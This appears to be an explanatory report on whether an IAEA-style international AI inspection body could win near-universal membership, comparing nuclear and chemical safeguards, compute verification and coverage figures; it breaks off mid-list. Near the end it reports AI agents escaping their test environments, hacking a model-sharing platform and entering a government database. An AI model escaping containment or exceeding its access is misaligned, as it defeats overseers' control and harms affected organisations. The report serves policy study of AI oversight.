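# Could a Global AI Inspection Body Reach Near-Universal Membership?

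## What would a global AI inspection body do, and what counts as joining it?

A global AI inspection body is a proposed international organisation that would set safety standards for advanced artificial intelligence and check whether states and companies follow them. The proposal dates from mid-2023, when academics, companies, governments, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General called for such a body (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Most versions are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which has monitored civilian nuclear technology since 1957. Some also borrow from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Nearly every state belongs to both organisations. Whether an AI body could match their membership depends a good deal on what it would inspect, because states that join would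 have to accept outside inspection.

Four terms recur in these proposals. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Verification means outsiders checking that a state or company is keeping a commitment. Safeguards are the declarations, monitoring and inspections that together show nobody is using a technology for a forbidden purpose.

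### How safeguards work

Under nuclear safeguards, a facility counts and measures its nuclear material and reports the type, quantity, form and location to the IAEA. The agency compares this report with what its inspectors find on site and calculates whether any material is missing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes this routine and sorts the agency's evidence into three streams: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, from news stories to information that one state volunteers about another. Analysts check each stream against the others and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery alongside material accounting and site visits. According to AMC Insights (2026), the agency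 carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

The agency has to establish that a state's declaration is both correct and complete, a distinction that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) carries over to AI. Suppose a state declares one data centre with 50,000 chips. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting and counting the chips. Completeness is harder to test, because they would need grounds for believing that the state has no other data centre, and they can't arrange a visit to one it hasn't declared.

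States also agree beforehand to what IAEA inspectors may see, and the agency cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. It reports its findings, and governments decide how to respond. An AI inspectorate would very likely have the same limits.

### What an AI inspector could look at

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the fullest official list of what inspectors might check: how many AI chips a developer has and how much energy they use, where the chips are, what data went into a model, whether a developer followed its declared safety procedures, and whether a system is being used in a particular field such as medicine or the military. The four methods it names are audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, measuring devices in or around the chips, and legal protection for employees who report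 violations.

Compute is the favourite point of control, and the Board's reasons for choosing it are mostly physical. Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of compute, large data centres are hard to hide, and chips can be counted. Suppliers can also withhold chips, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has leaked. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain, where many steps have between one and three manufacturers, with the nuclear trade, where each sensitive item on the exporters' control list has between 6 and 59.

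An inspectorate could keep a register of who holds each chip and check the register's accuracy. In one method that Belfield describes, the inspector sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. A chip that has moved to another continent takes measurably longer to answer, and response time is harder to fake than a satellite-navigation signal. Inside a data centre, inspectors could pick chips or racks at random and look for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

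Large training runs also leave evidence. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Under a scheme the Board calls promising, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the firm renting out the chips would confirm the notice before switching them on.

Model evaluations, which test what a finished model can do, come closest to measuring what worries governments, but they are the weakest evidence available. The UK government's AI testing institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe (cited in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Small changes in a test's wording can change the result, and no tester can list every dangerous ability in advance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026)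 traces the problem to the analogy with nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, but judging what an AI system can do requires an examiner of comparable capability.

The remaining option is to use company records to check whether a firm followed its published safety policy, including whether it gave notice of a new model, gave testers the access it had promised, and maintained the level of security it had announced. This is cheap and needs no new technology, but it relies heavily on what the company chose to write down.

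None of this is ready for use between rivals. The Board reports that expert estimates for verification built into chips run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". States may fear that inspectors who learn where their chips are will also learn other secrets. A developer who dislikes the rules can also rent computing capacity in a country that does not apply them. This is the clearest technical argument for wide membership, since a forbidden training run could move to any non-member state with spare data centres. Belfield calls such a state a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

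### Three designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the field, describes four possible institutions. One would build scientific consensus, one would spread access to AI, and one would run joint safety research. Only the fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would check compliance, and the paper lists monitoring only as a possible function. It describes several levels of monitoring. At the least intrusive level, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. At a more intrusive level, the organisation examines whether a country's regulations and enforcement meet the standard, as the UN's aviation agency does. At the most intrusive level, it detects and inspects large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder with each level. Treaty scholars would say that each level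 adds depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states do what they otherwise would not.

Belfield's International AI Agency is near the top of that ladder. It would write safeguard standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and benefit sharing, which means giving members access to AI models, compute, training or revenue in return for joining. Its inspectors would examine firms and facilities directly. A rival proposal by Trager and co-authors would instead certify whole jurisdictions and leave the firms to national regulators. The agency's monitoring would start with published documents, move on to remote cryptographic checks that don't reveal what is being computed, and end with physical inspection. Inspectors would visit only the largest chip clusters, partly to protect trade secrets.

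*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It is much stricter than Belfield's proposal because it would stop frontier development, which Belfield's agency would allow under supervision. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a Coalition Technical Body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23. The body would have divisions for tracking chips and their manufacture, verifying what chips are doing, and controlling research, which would include interviewing scientists. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips,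 about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations takes two years without a pause, or about four years at a more realistic half speed. A cheat with a small unmonitored cluster would therefore progress very slowly towards a forbidden model. But at full speed the same cluster could complete 10^22 operations in about a week, so some of the mid-sized runs that the draft would have monitored could take place in unmonitored buildings.

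There is no agreed threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in the treaty proposals they reviewed, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have broken the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Where the limit is set affects membership because it determines how many states have anything to inspect. A 16-chip limit would cover sites in a great many states, including university computing centres, while most states would have nothing to inspect if inspectors visited only the world's largest clusters.

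### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA verification tools. She judges each counterpart by how technically difficult it would be, whether it needs several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools at length and leaves aside the usual argument over whether AI needs its own IAEA.

An open-source database scores highest. The IAEA runs one that collects news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then remove errors. Researchers could build the same thing for AI without needing permission. Voluntary reporting scores in the middle. States already tell the IAEA more than they must, such as details of shipping routes or small transactions, and AI companies similarly publish "system cards" describing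 a new model's abilities and risks. Companies could also report incidents or the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards, if they were willing. Hardware inventory lists, which score low, would be confidential declarations of every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre. They are the closest equivalent to the list of nuclear material that safeguards start from.

The tools that Krawec finds easiest to copy need no members, which is awkward for anyone who wants a membership organisation. The low score for inventories should not count for too much, though. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound and marks it down because no authority exists that could demand the lists. Most of that objection would go if governments founded one. The review shows that joining, in practice, means giving inspectors access to evidence they cannot collect from outside.

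### Four things that "membership" can mean

A state can belong to an organisation, be party to a treaty, have a safeguards agreement in force, or receive inspectors. In everyday use, "joining" can mean any of these, but the nuclear case shows that a state can do some of them without the others.

Members of the IAEA take part in its conferences and help fund it. Belfield counted 178 of the 193 UN member states as members in 2024. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a separate agreement. Its parties, the states it legally binds, all renounce nuclear weapons except for five recognised nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues put the number of parties at 191. India, Pakistan and Israel are members of the IAEA but never signed the NPT, so they are holdouts from the treaty, meaning states that stay outside a body most others have joined. Even more states have joined the treaty but not the agency.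 At most 175 of the agency's 178 members are parties to the treaty, so at least 16 of the treaty's 191 parties are not members of the agency.

Neither status determines what inspectors may see. That depends on the state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, of which there are several kinds. A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which they choose which civilian sites to open. A state with little or no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the routine duties. An Additional Protocol widens the agency's access. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspection only at particular facilities. Rules like these are tiered obligations, under which any state can belong but its duties grow with what it has or does. A small island state may belong to the agency and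 the treaty, have an agreement in force, and hardly ever see an inspector, while India, outside the treaty, receives them regularly.

Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is automatically a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues works the same way, with its parties making up the coalition. Belfield separates treaty from membership, pairing his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement whose parties would refuse to export advanced chips to states that fail the agency's safeguards. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the members would all be states or would include companies and civil society groups. In any of these designs, signing would settle little, because a treaty binds nobody until it has the ratifications its entry-into-force clause requires, which may be a set number or those of particular states.

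### Three ways to measure participation

Near-universal membership means membership of all but a handful of the world's states, as in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It is a count of flags. One could also ask what share of the world's people live in member states, which matters if the body claims to speak for humanity. An inspector would care most about coverage, the share of the inspected activity that lies in states that accept inspection. For frontier AI,

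coverage = frontier compute in states that accept inspection ÷ frontier compute in all states.

A member that has not agreed to inspection adds to the count of states and nothing to coverage.

Suppose two states hold 90% of the world's compute and stay out, while the other 191 members of the United Nations join and open their data centres. The body would then include 99% of UN members, but its coverage would be only 10% of the world's compute. By the usual standard, which counts member states, it would still be one of the most successful treaty organisations in history.

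The real figures are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that, as of October 2026, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China. The table applies those shares to four hypothetical bodies, using populations of roughly 350 million for the United States, 1.4 billion for China and 8.3 billion for the world.

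| States that accept inspection | Share of states | Share of population | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the United States and China | 99% | 79% | 18% |
| All except the United States | 99.5% | 96% | 28% |
| All except China | 99.5% | 83% | 90% |
| The United States and China alone | 1% | 21% | 82% |

The gap is widening, with the American share of newly acquired compute rising to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same study by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. By the report's figures, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker.

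These figures cover AI compute in general, which is a rough proxy for frontier compute. Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The compute used to train notable models is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all of it on a dashboard that Poleg maintains from Epoch's data. On that measure, the body with 99% of states would have almost nothing to inspect.

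Coverage also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies held 71%. Many developers rent their chips, so the user may be neither the owner nor based where the chips are. Location is the better basis for coverage, because an inspector needs the consent of the state where the chips are. Even so, if an American firm trains a model in a rented data center in Malaysia, Malaysia can let inspectors into the building, but the training records may well be in California.

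All of these shares also depend on knowing where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them. If China joined an inspection body, its whole share would officially count towards coverage, but inspectors would still have to find the smuggled chips.

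## How did the nuclear and chemical inspection bodies come to include nearly every state?

Both bodies started with a minority of the world's states and grew over decades. The IAEA opened in 1957 with 26 members and took 52 years to reach 150. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, once the required 43 states had ratified it, and two of the five recognised nuclear powers stayed out until 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention grew faster, from 87 parties in 1997 to 189 in 2013, though negotiating the text had taken thirteen years.

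| | In force | States at the start | Later counts | Latest count | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | July 1957 | 26 | 150 (2009), 168 (2017), 178 (2023) | 181 (December 2025) | North Korea and about a dozen mostly small states |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 43 (the number required) | | 191 | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | 87 | 189 (2013), 192 (2015) | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |

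The NPT total includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, though the other parties have never settled whether it actually left. Iranian legislators have drafted several bills to withdraw from the treaty and are waiting for a decision from the leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

### An agency that asked little of its members

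President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. From the start, it was meant to spread civilian nuclear technology as well as oversee it. Noah Mayhew, a researcher in Vienna, says the two missions have always been "on the same footing" (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*).

The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, according to the agency's membership list, and 26 states had ratified by the time it did so on 29 July 1957, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). The statute, available in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set light terms for membership. Any member of the United Nations or one of its specialised agencies could become a founder by signing within ninety days and ratifying. Later applicants need a recommendation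 from the agency's Board of Governors and a vote of its General Conference. Members can ask for help with research, materials, equipment and training. The statute provides for safeguards on projects the agency assists, and on anything else only if the states concerned request it.

A state could join the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 without opening anything to inspectors. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all joined that year, and membership did not stop them from later building nuclear weapons.

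The statute also divided power in a way that suited both large and small states. Each member has one vote in the General Conference, but the Board does most of the governing. Ten Board seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has none of those ten members, the most advanced member in that region also gets a seat. The leading nuclear states could therefore be confident that a majority of small states would not run the inspectorate.

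Growth after that was slow. China joined in 1984, according to a list of accession dates hosted by UN-Oceans. The total reached 150 only in 2009, when Bahrain, Burundi, Congo, Lesotho and Oman ratified, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA counts 150 members* (2009). It was 181 in December 2025, according to ABC 17 News, an American broadcaster. In September 2026 the General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd member, but its membership would take effect only after it deposited its acceptance of the statute, according to 华声在线's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026).

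The states that have joined the IAEA recently are mostly small, and inspection doesn't seem to be why they joined. The Maldives applied because it wanted nuclear medicine for cancer patients and technical help with development, according to the Atoll Times' *Maldives accepted as new IAEA member state*. The states still outside are also mostly small. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile written before the latest members joined, lists 16 non-members, including Andorra, Bhutan, Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu. North Korea, which left the agency in 1994, is the only non-member with a significant nuclear programme.

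### The treaty that made inspection compulsory

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliged most states to accept inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote it together and presented identical drafts at the disarmament talks in Geneva in August 1967. They left the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states had ratified it.

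The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and requires every other party to accept comprehensive safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises the right of all parties to civilian nuclear technology and commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament.

A committee open to all IAEA members wrote a model agreement setting out what the inspectors would do, and the Board approved it in 1971. The standard text made joining easier, because a small foreign ministry could sign it without negotiating its own inspection regime from scratch. Even so, the last signatures took half a century. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found four states without a comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea,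 Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan is not a party to the treaty. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026).

Industrial states without nuclear weapons were more reluctant than small states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Italy ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976. All three had large nuclear industries, and they worried that inspections would burden their firms and expose commercial secrets while American and British competitors went uninspected. President Johnson tried to address this concern in December 1967 by promising to open American civilian facilities to the same safeguards.

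States with nuclear weapons or serious weapons programmes joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty next. South Africa acceded in 1991, after dismantling its six bombs. China and France followed in 1992, Ukraine in 1994 after agreeing to send its Soviet warheads to Russia, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Cuba did not join until 2002, 34 years after the treaty opened for signature. Leaving aside states that became independent later, every state had then joined except the three nuclear-armed states that never signed.

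### How small states came in cheaply

About half the states under nuclear safeguards have almost nothing to safeguard. The IAEA Board created the Small Quantities Protocol for them in 1974 as an attachment to the standard safeguards agreement.

1. The state signs the same comprehensive agreement as every other non-nuclear party. Its legal promise covers all its nuclear material, now and in future.
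2. It adds the protocol, on the basis that its holdings are below set limits. The limits are about one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium, ten tonnes of natural uranium, and twenty tonnes of thorium, and no facility may contain nuclear material.
3. The protocol suspends most of the agreement's working provisions. In the original text these included the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out verification in the country.
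4. The state still has to report imports and exports, and must tell the agency before it introduces material into a facility.
5. If the state outgrows the limits, the suspended provisions apply. No new treaty is necessary.

By 30 June 2025, 99 of the 183 states with comprehensive agreements had the protocol, 86 in a revised version and 13 still in the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most of these 99 states need to do only a little paperwork each year to take part.

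The original protocol expected the agency to accept that a state had little material, without requiring the state to file the report that would show this or giving inspectors the right to check.

In 2005 the Board concluded that the original protocol was a weakness in the system. The revised text restores the requirement for an initial report and the right to inspect, requires a state to give notice as soon as it decides to build a facility, and excludes any state that already has a facility or plans one. The Board could not impose the revision, so each state had to agree to it through an exchange of letters, and many were slow to do so. Saudi Arabia rescinded its original protocol only in 2024, when it was already building a research reactor.

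The agency eventually applied some pressure of its own. For 2024 it declined to draw any safeguards conclusion for 15 states because they still used the old text, up from none the year before, according to a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. Two of the 15 had left the list by mid-2025. These states had joined because the terms demanded little of them, and two decades later the agency was still asking some of them to accept slightly more demanding ones.

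### Inspection in proportion to capability

Among states that do have nuclear industries, the agency varies its effort. Its analysts work out every route a state could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class routes of two years or less as near-term, two to five years as medium-term, and five years or more as long-term. The agency inspects short routes, and routes through plutonium or highly enriched uranium, most often and most intensively.

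A country with power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant will usually see inspectors less often than one that also has such a plant. The IAEA says its aim is to "differentiate between States without discrimination". By mid-2025 it had written or updated plans on this basis for 45 states, nearly all of which could expect the same number of inspections as before or fewer.

This makes universal membership affordable for the inspectorate as well as its members. If the agency had to visit all 191 states under safeguards equally often, it would waste most of its budget.

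### Lighter terms for the nuclear powers

The five recognised nuclear powers received the most lenient terms, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the model. Under their voluntary offer agreements, the agency inspects only some of the civilian facilities these states put forward, and the states may withdraw material from safeguards. Britain's agreement came into force in 1978, the American one in 1980 and China's in 1989.

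The IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across the five countries in 2024, according to JAEA's table, so the states with the largest nuclear arsenals had among the fewest inspected sites.

Voluntary offer agreements let the recognized nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to open to inspectors. This made some sense because the inspectors' job was to stop more states from getting the bomb, and nobody needed an inspector to establish that the Soviet Union already had one. A body meant to control frontier AI would have to inspect the countries already at the frontier. If the United States and China joined on voluntary offer terms, inspectors would have access to most of the world's AI compute only where the two governments chose to allow it.

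### A deeper layer that fewer states accepted

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Some of the work had taken place at a site where inspectors had been visiting other buildings. They had been checking what Iraq declared and had few means of looking for anything else.

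The Board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for short-notice access to places outside the declared facilities and take environmental samples there. The protocol is voluntary, but the EU and Japan now treat it, together with a comprehensive agreement, as the standard for verification.

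By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)* (2026). The five nuclear powers and India have narrower additional protocols.

The number of states falls as the inspection requirements become stricter. The NPT has 186 non-nuclear parties. About 185 of them have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and 140 have added the Additional Protocol. For 2025, the agency was prepared to conclude that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states, while its evaluation of another 63 continued, according to EEAS. The 140 states with the Additional Protocol are probably better evidence of how many will accept intrusive inspection than the treaty's 191 total parties, which show that nearly every state will sign a treaty.

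### Chemical weapons: one rule for everybody

Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty began in 1980. The text opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. The treaty needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and 87 states had ratified it by the day it did.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every party. Each must give up chemical weapons and destroy any stockpile it has while inspectors watch. The United States and Russia accepted these rules even though they owned by far the largest stockpiles. They could do so because they had largely lost interest in the weapons. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stockpiles.

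A state's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on what chemicals and plants it has. The convention sorts chemicals into lists by their usefulness in weapons and importance to industry, and a state must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. A country without such plants has little to declare or show inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does this work with about 500 staff, a fifth as many as the IAEA.

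Most industrial states ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention early, and small or poor ones came later. The Arms Control Association lists Australia, Austria and Argentina as ratifying in 1994 and 1995, Afghanistan and Andorra in 2003, Antigua and Barbuda in 2005 and Angola in 2015. The delay usually didn't mean that a government wanted nerve gas. In Global Issues' *Chemical Arms Treaty Holdouts Include Volatile Syria* (2012), John Hart, a chemical weapons specialist at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggested that Somalia and South Sudan had other priorities.

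The harder holdouts had reasons that more diplomacy about chemicals would not remove. Egypt has long tied its position to Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel has never ratified the treaty, but it signed in 1993 and has sent observers to the parties' annual conferences, which Hart read as a sign that it might ratify if the region's politics changed. North Korea did not respond to the organisation's approaches, and *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*, a 2015 post on the specialist blog The Trench, rated the chance of it joining soon as about zero.

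Syria was the exception, and it joined under threat. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb. Washington and Moscow then proposed that Syria hand over its weapons under the convention, which had 189 parties and seven holdouts at the time, according to Global Issues' *Even if Syria Complies on Chemical Arms, Six Others Still at Large* (2013). Syria acceded within days. The organisation oversaw the destruction of the stockpile that Syria declared, but its investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined. Joint pressure from two great powers got Syria to join quickly, but it did not make Syria's declaration complete.

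### Why did states join?

There are three main explanations for the NPT's membership, and they lead to different advice about AI.

One explanation is that states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons because another state protected them. West Germany, Italy and Japan all had American guarantees. States outside the alliances got much less. In June 1968 the Security Council welcomed a statement by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union that they would act through the Council if a nuclear power attacked a non-nuclear party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but any of the five permanent members could veto such action. India sought a firmer guarantee against China in the 1960s, did not get one it trusted, and stayed out of the treaty. Protection therefore explains why the allies joined and helps explain why India did not, but it does little to explain why Lesotho or Fiji signed.

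A second explanation is that states joined for reactors, fuel and training. This fits the IAEA's membership well, as the Maldives' application suggests. It fits the NPT less well, because the agency's technical help was also open to members that never signed the treaty, such as India and Pakistan. Suppliers gave states more reason to sign. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny* (2020), argued from case studies of states' decisions on the NPT that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade governments to join, particularly after India's 1974 nuclear test led the main exporters to attach conditions to their sales.

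The third account is that the superpowers imposed the treaty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman defend it in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), using a formal model and the historical record. They argue that each superpower stood to lose if the other's friends acquired nuclear weapons, and that each had influence over its own side that the other lacked. Both therefore gained if both used that influence to prevent proliferation. On this view, the promises to other states mattered less than the bargain between Washington and Moscow.

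The cases of the two Koreas support Coe and Vaynman's argument. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, while the United States and Canada were making nuclear cooperation conditional on ratification. North Korea acceded in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with power reactors. Both cases also show that the effect of pressure is difficult to separate from the appeal of technology, since the supplier states applied pressure by making access to reactors conditional on joining.

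The theory that superpower collusion drove membership fits the dates less well. South Africa, China, France, Argentina, Brazil and Cuba all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Cold War, five of the six after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Collusion can't have driven those decisions directly, though the habits and supply rules the superpowers had created may have. The superpowers also didn't force Israel, India or Pakistan to sign. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Gibbons gives more of the credit to decades of patient American diplomacy and argues that the states most embedded in the American-led order needed the least persuasion.

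A related suspicion is that the NPT simply attracted states that never wanted nuclear weapons. Comparing members with non-members cannot settle this, because the two groups differed before anybody signed. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) used states' records of treaty commitments to estimate their underlying preferences, and found that ratifying the NPT was still associated with less pursuit of nuclear weapons once those preferences were taken into account. The study examined the treaty's effect after states joined, so it doesn't show which inducements brought them in, but it is evidence against the idea that no state gave anything up by signing.

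Joining still required little of many states. More than half of those with comprehensive agreements hold so little nuclear material that they qualify for the Small Quantities Protocol. They had no weapons option to give up, so ordinary diplomacy and a standard text were probably enough to bring them in. The three explanations compete only over perhaps thirty or forty states with the industry to build a bomb. For those states, the record suggests that pressure and protection mattered more than any general offer of technology.

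### Nearly all states and no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, by comparison, required even less of its parties. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, again sponsored by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Parties promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but there is no inspectorate to check that they comply. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

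The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted to a biological weapons programme in 1992. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States then rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence and company secrets at risk. The convention now has more than 180 parties and a support unit of a few people in Geneva.

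The chemical weapons convention, which has inspectors, attracted more states than the biological weapons convention, which has none. In 2015 the biological convention had 173 parties after forty years in force, according to The Trench, and the chemical convention had 192 after eighteen. Inspection evidently did not deter many governments. The chemical body had a permanent staff who could press the remaining states to join and help them write the necessary laws, and its rules restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. The biological convention had no such staff or trade restrictions. An AI body would gain little by dropping inspection to attract small states, since most of them would have nothing to inspect.

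### What carries over to AI

The number of places to inspect is the most encouraging part of the comparison. Nuclear inspectors cover more than 1,300 facilities. Belfield expects that a regime for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because so few can pay for the hardware. He admits that the case would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many distant sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed.

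Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it looks. Most chemical plants are private too, and the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with trade secrets by consulting manufacturers and letting plant managers cover equipment or documents unrelated to the inspection. AI companies may be harder to satisfy because their most valuable possession is the model itself, which may be what the inspector wants to examine. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by counting chips instead of testing models.

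The largest AI data centres would be hard to hide, but their past use may be harder to establish than that of a nuclear plant. Belfield estimates that a data centre for the largest training run feasible by 2030 would draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Enriching uranium sheds particles that inspectors can swab from a wall years later, so they can often reconstruct what happened at an undeclared plant even if they arrive late. Chips retain no such trace of past work, so inspectors who arrive late at a data centre may be unable to tell what it was used for unless someone has kept the logs.

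The precedents are least encouraging on speed. The model safeguards agreement came 14 years after the IAEA's founding, and the Board approved the Additional Protocol 26 years after that. Another 29 years later, about a quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements have still not adopted the protocol. Belfield notes that the nuclear regime took decades, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. The two models were four years apart. An AI agreement that needed a fresh ratification from every member each time its technical limits changed would be out of date most of the time, so the parties would have to let a board revise those limits by vote.

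The Small Quantities Protocol could be adapted to AI fairly directly. A state with no large data centres would sign the full agreement, declare that it was below the compute limit, and have almost no other obligations until it crossed that limit. But importing chips is much faster than building a reactor, which gives neighbouring countries years of warning. An AI protocol would therefore need, from the start, to require an initial declaration and notice of any large data centre at the planning stage, and to give inspectors a right to visit. The nuclear protocol lacked equivalent provisions for thirty years.

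## Which governments want such a body for AI, and which object?

In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries asked UN members to consider an institution that could help verify what AI developers are doing. Two days later the United States told the Security Council that it wanted no new global governance structure. By then China had founded an AI organisation with 28 other states, but gave it no inspectors. Many other governments seem to care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.

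Most of this interest is recent. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly that month, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents had added to the interest. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by the company broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

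### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal on 21 September. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
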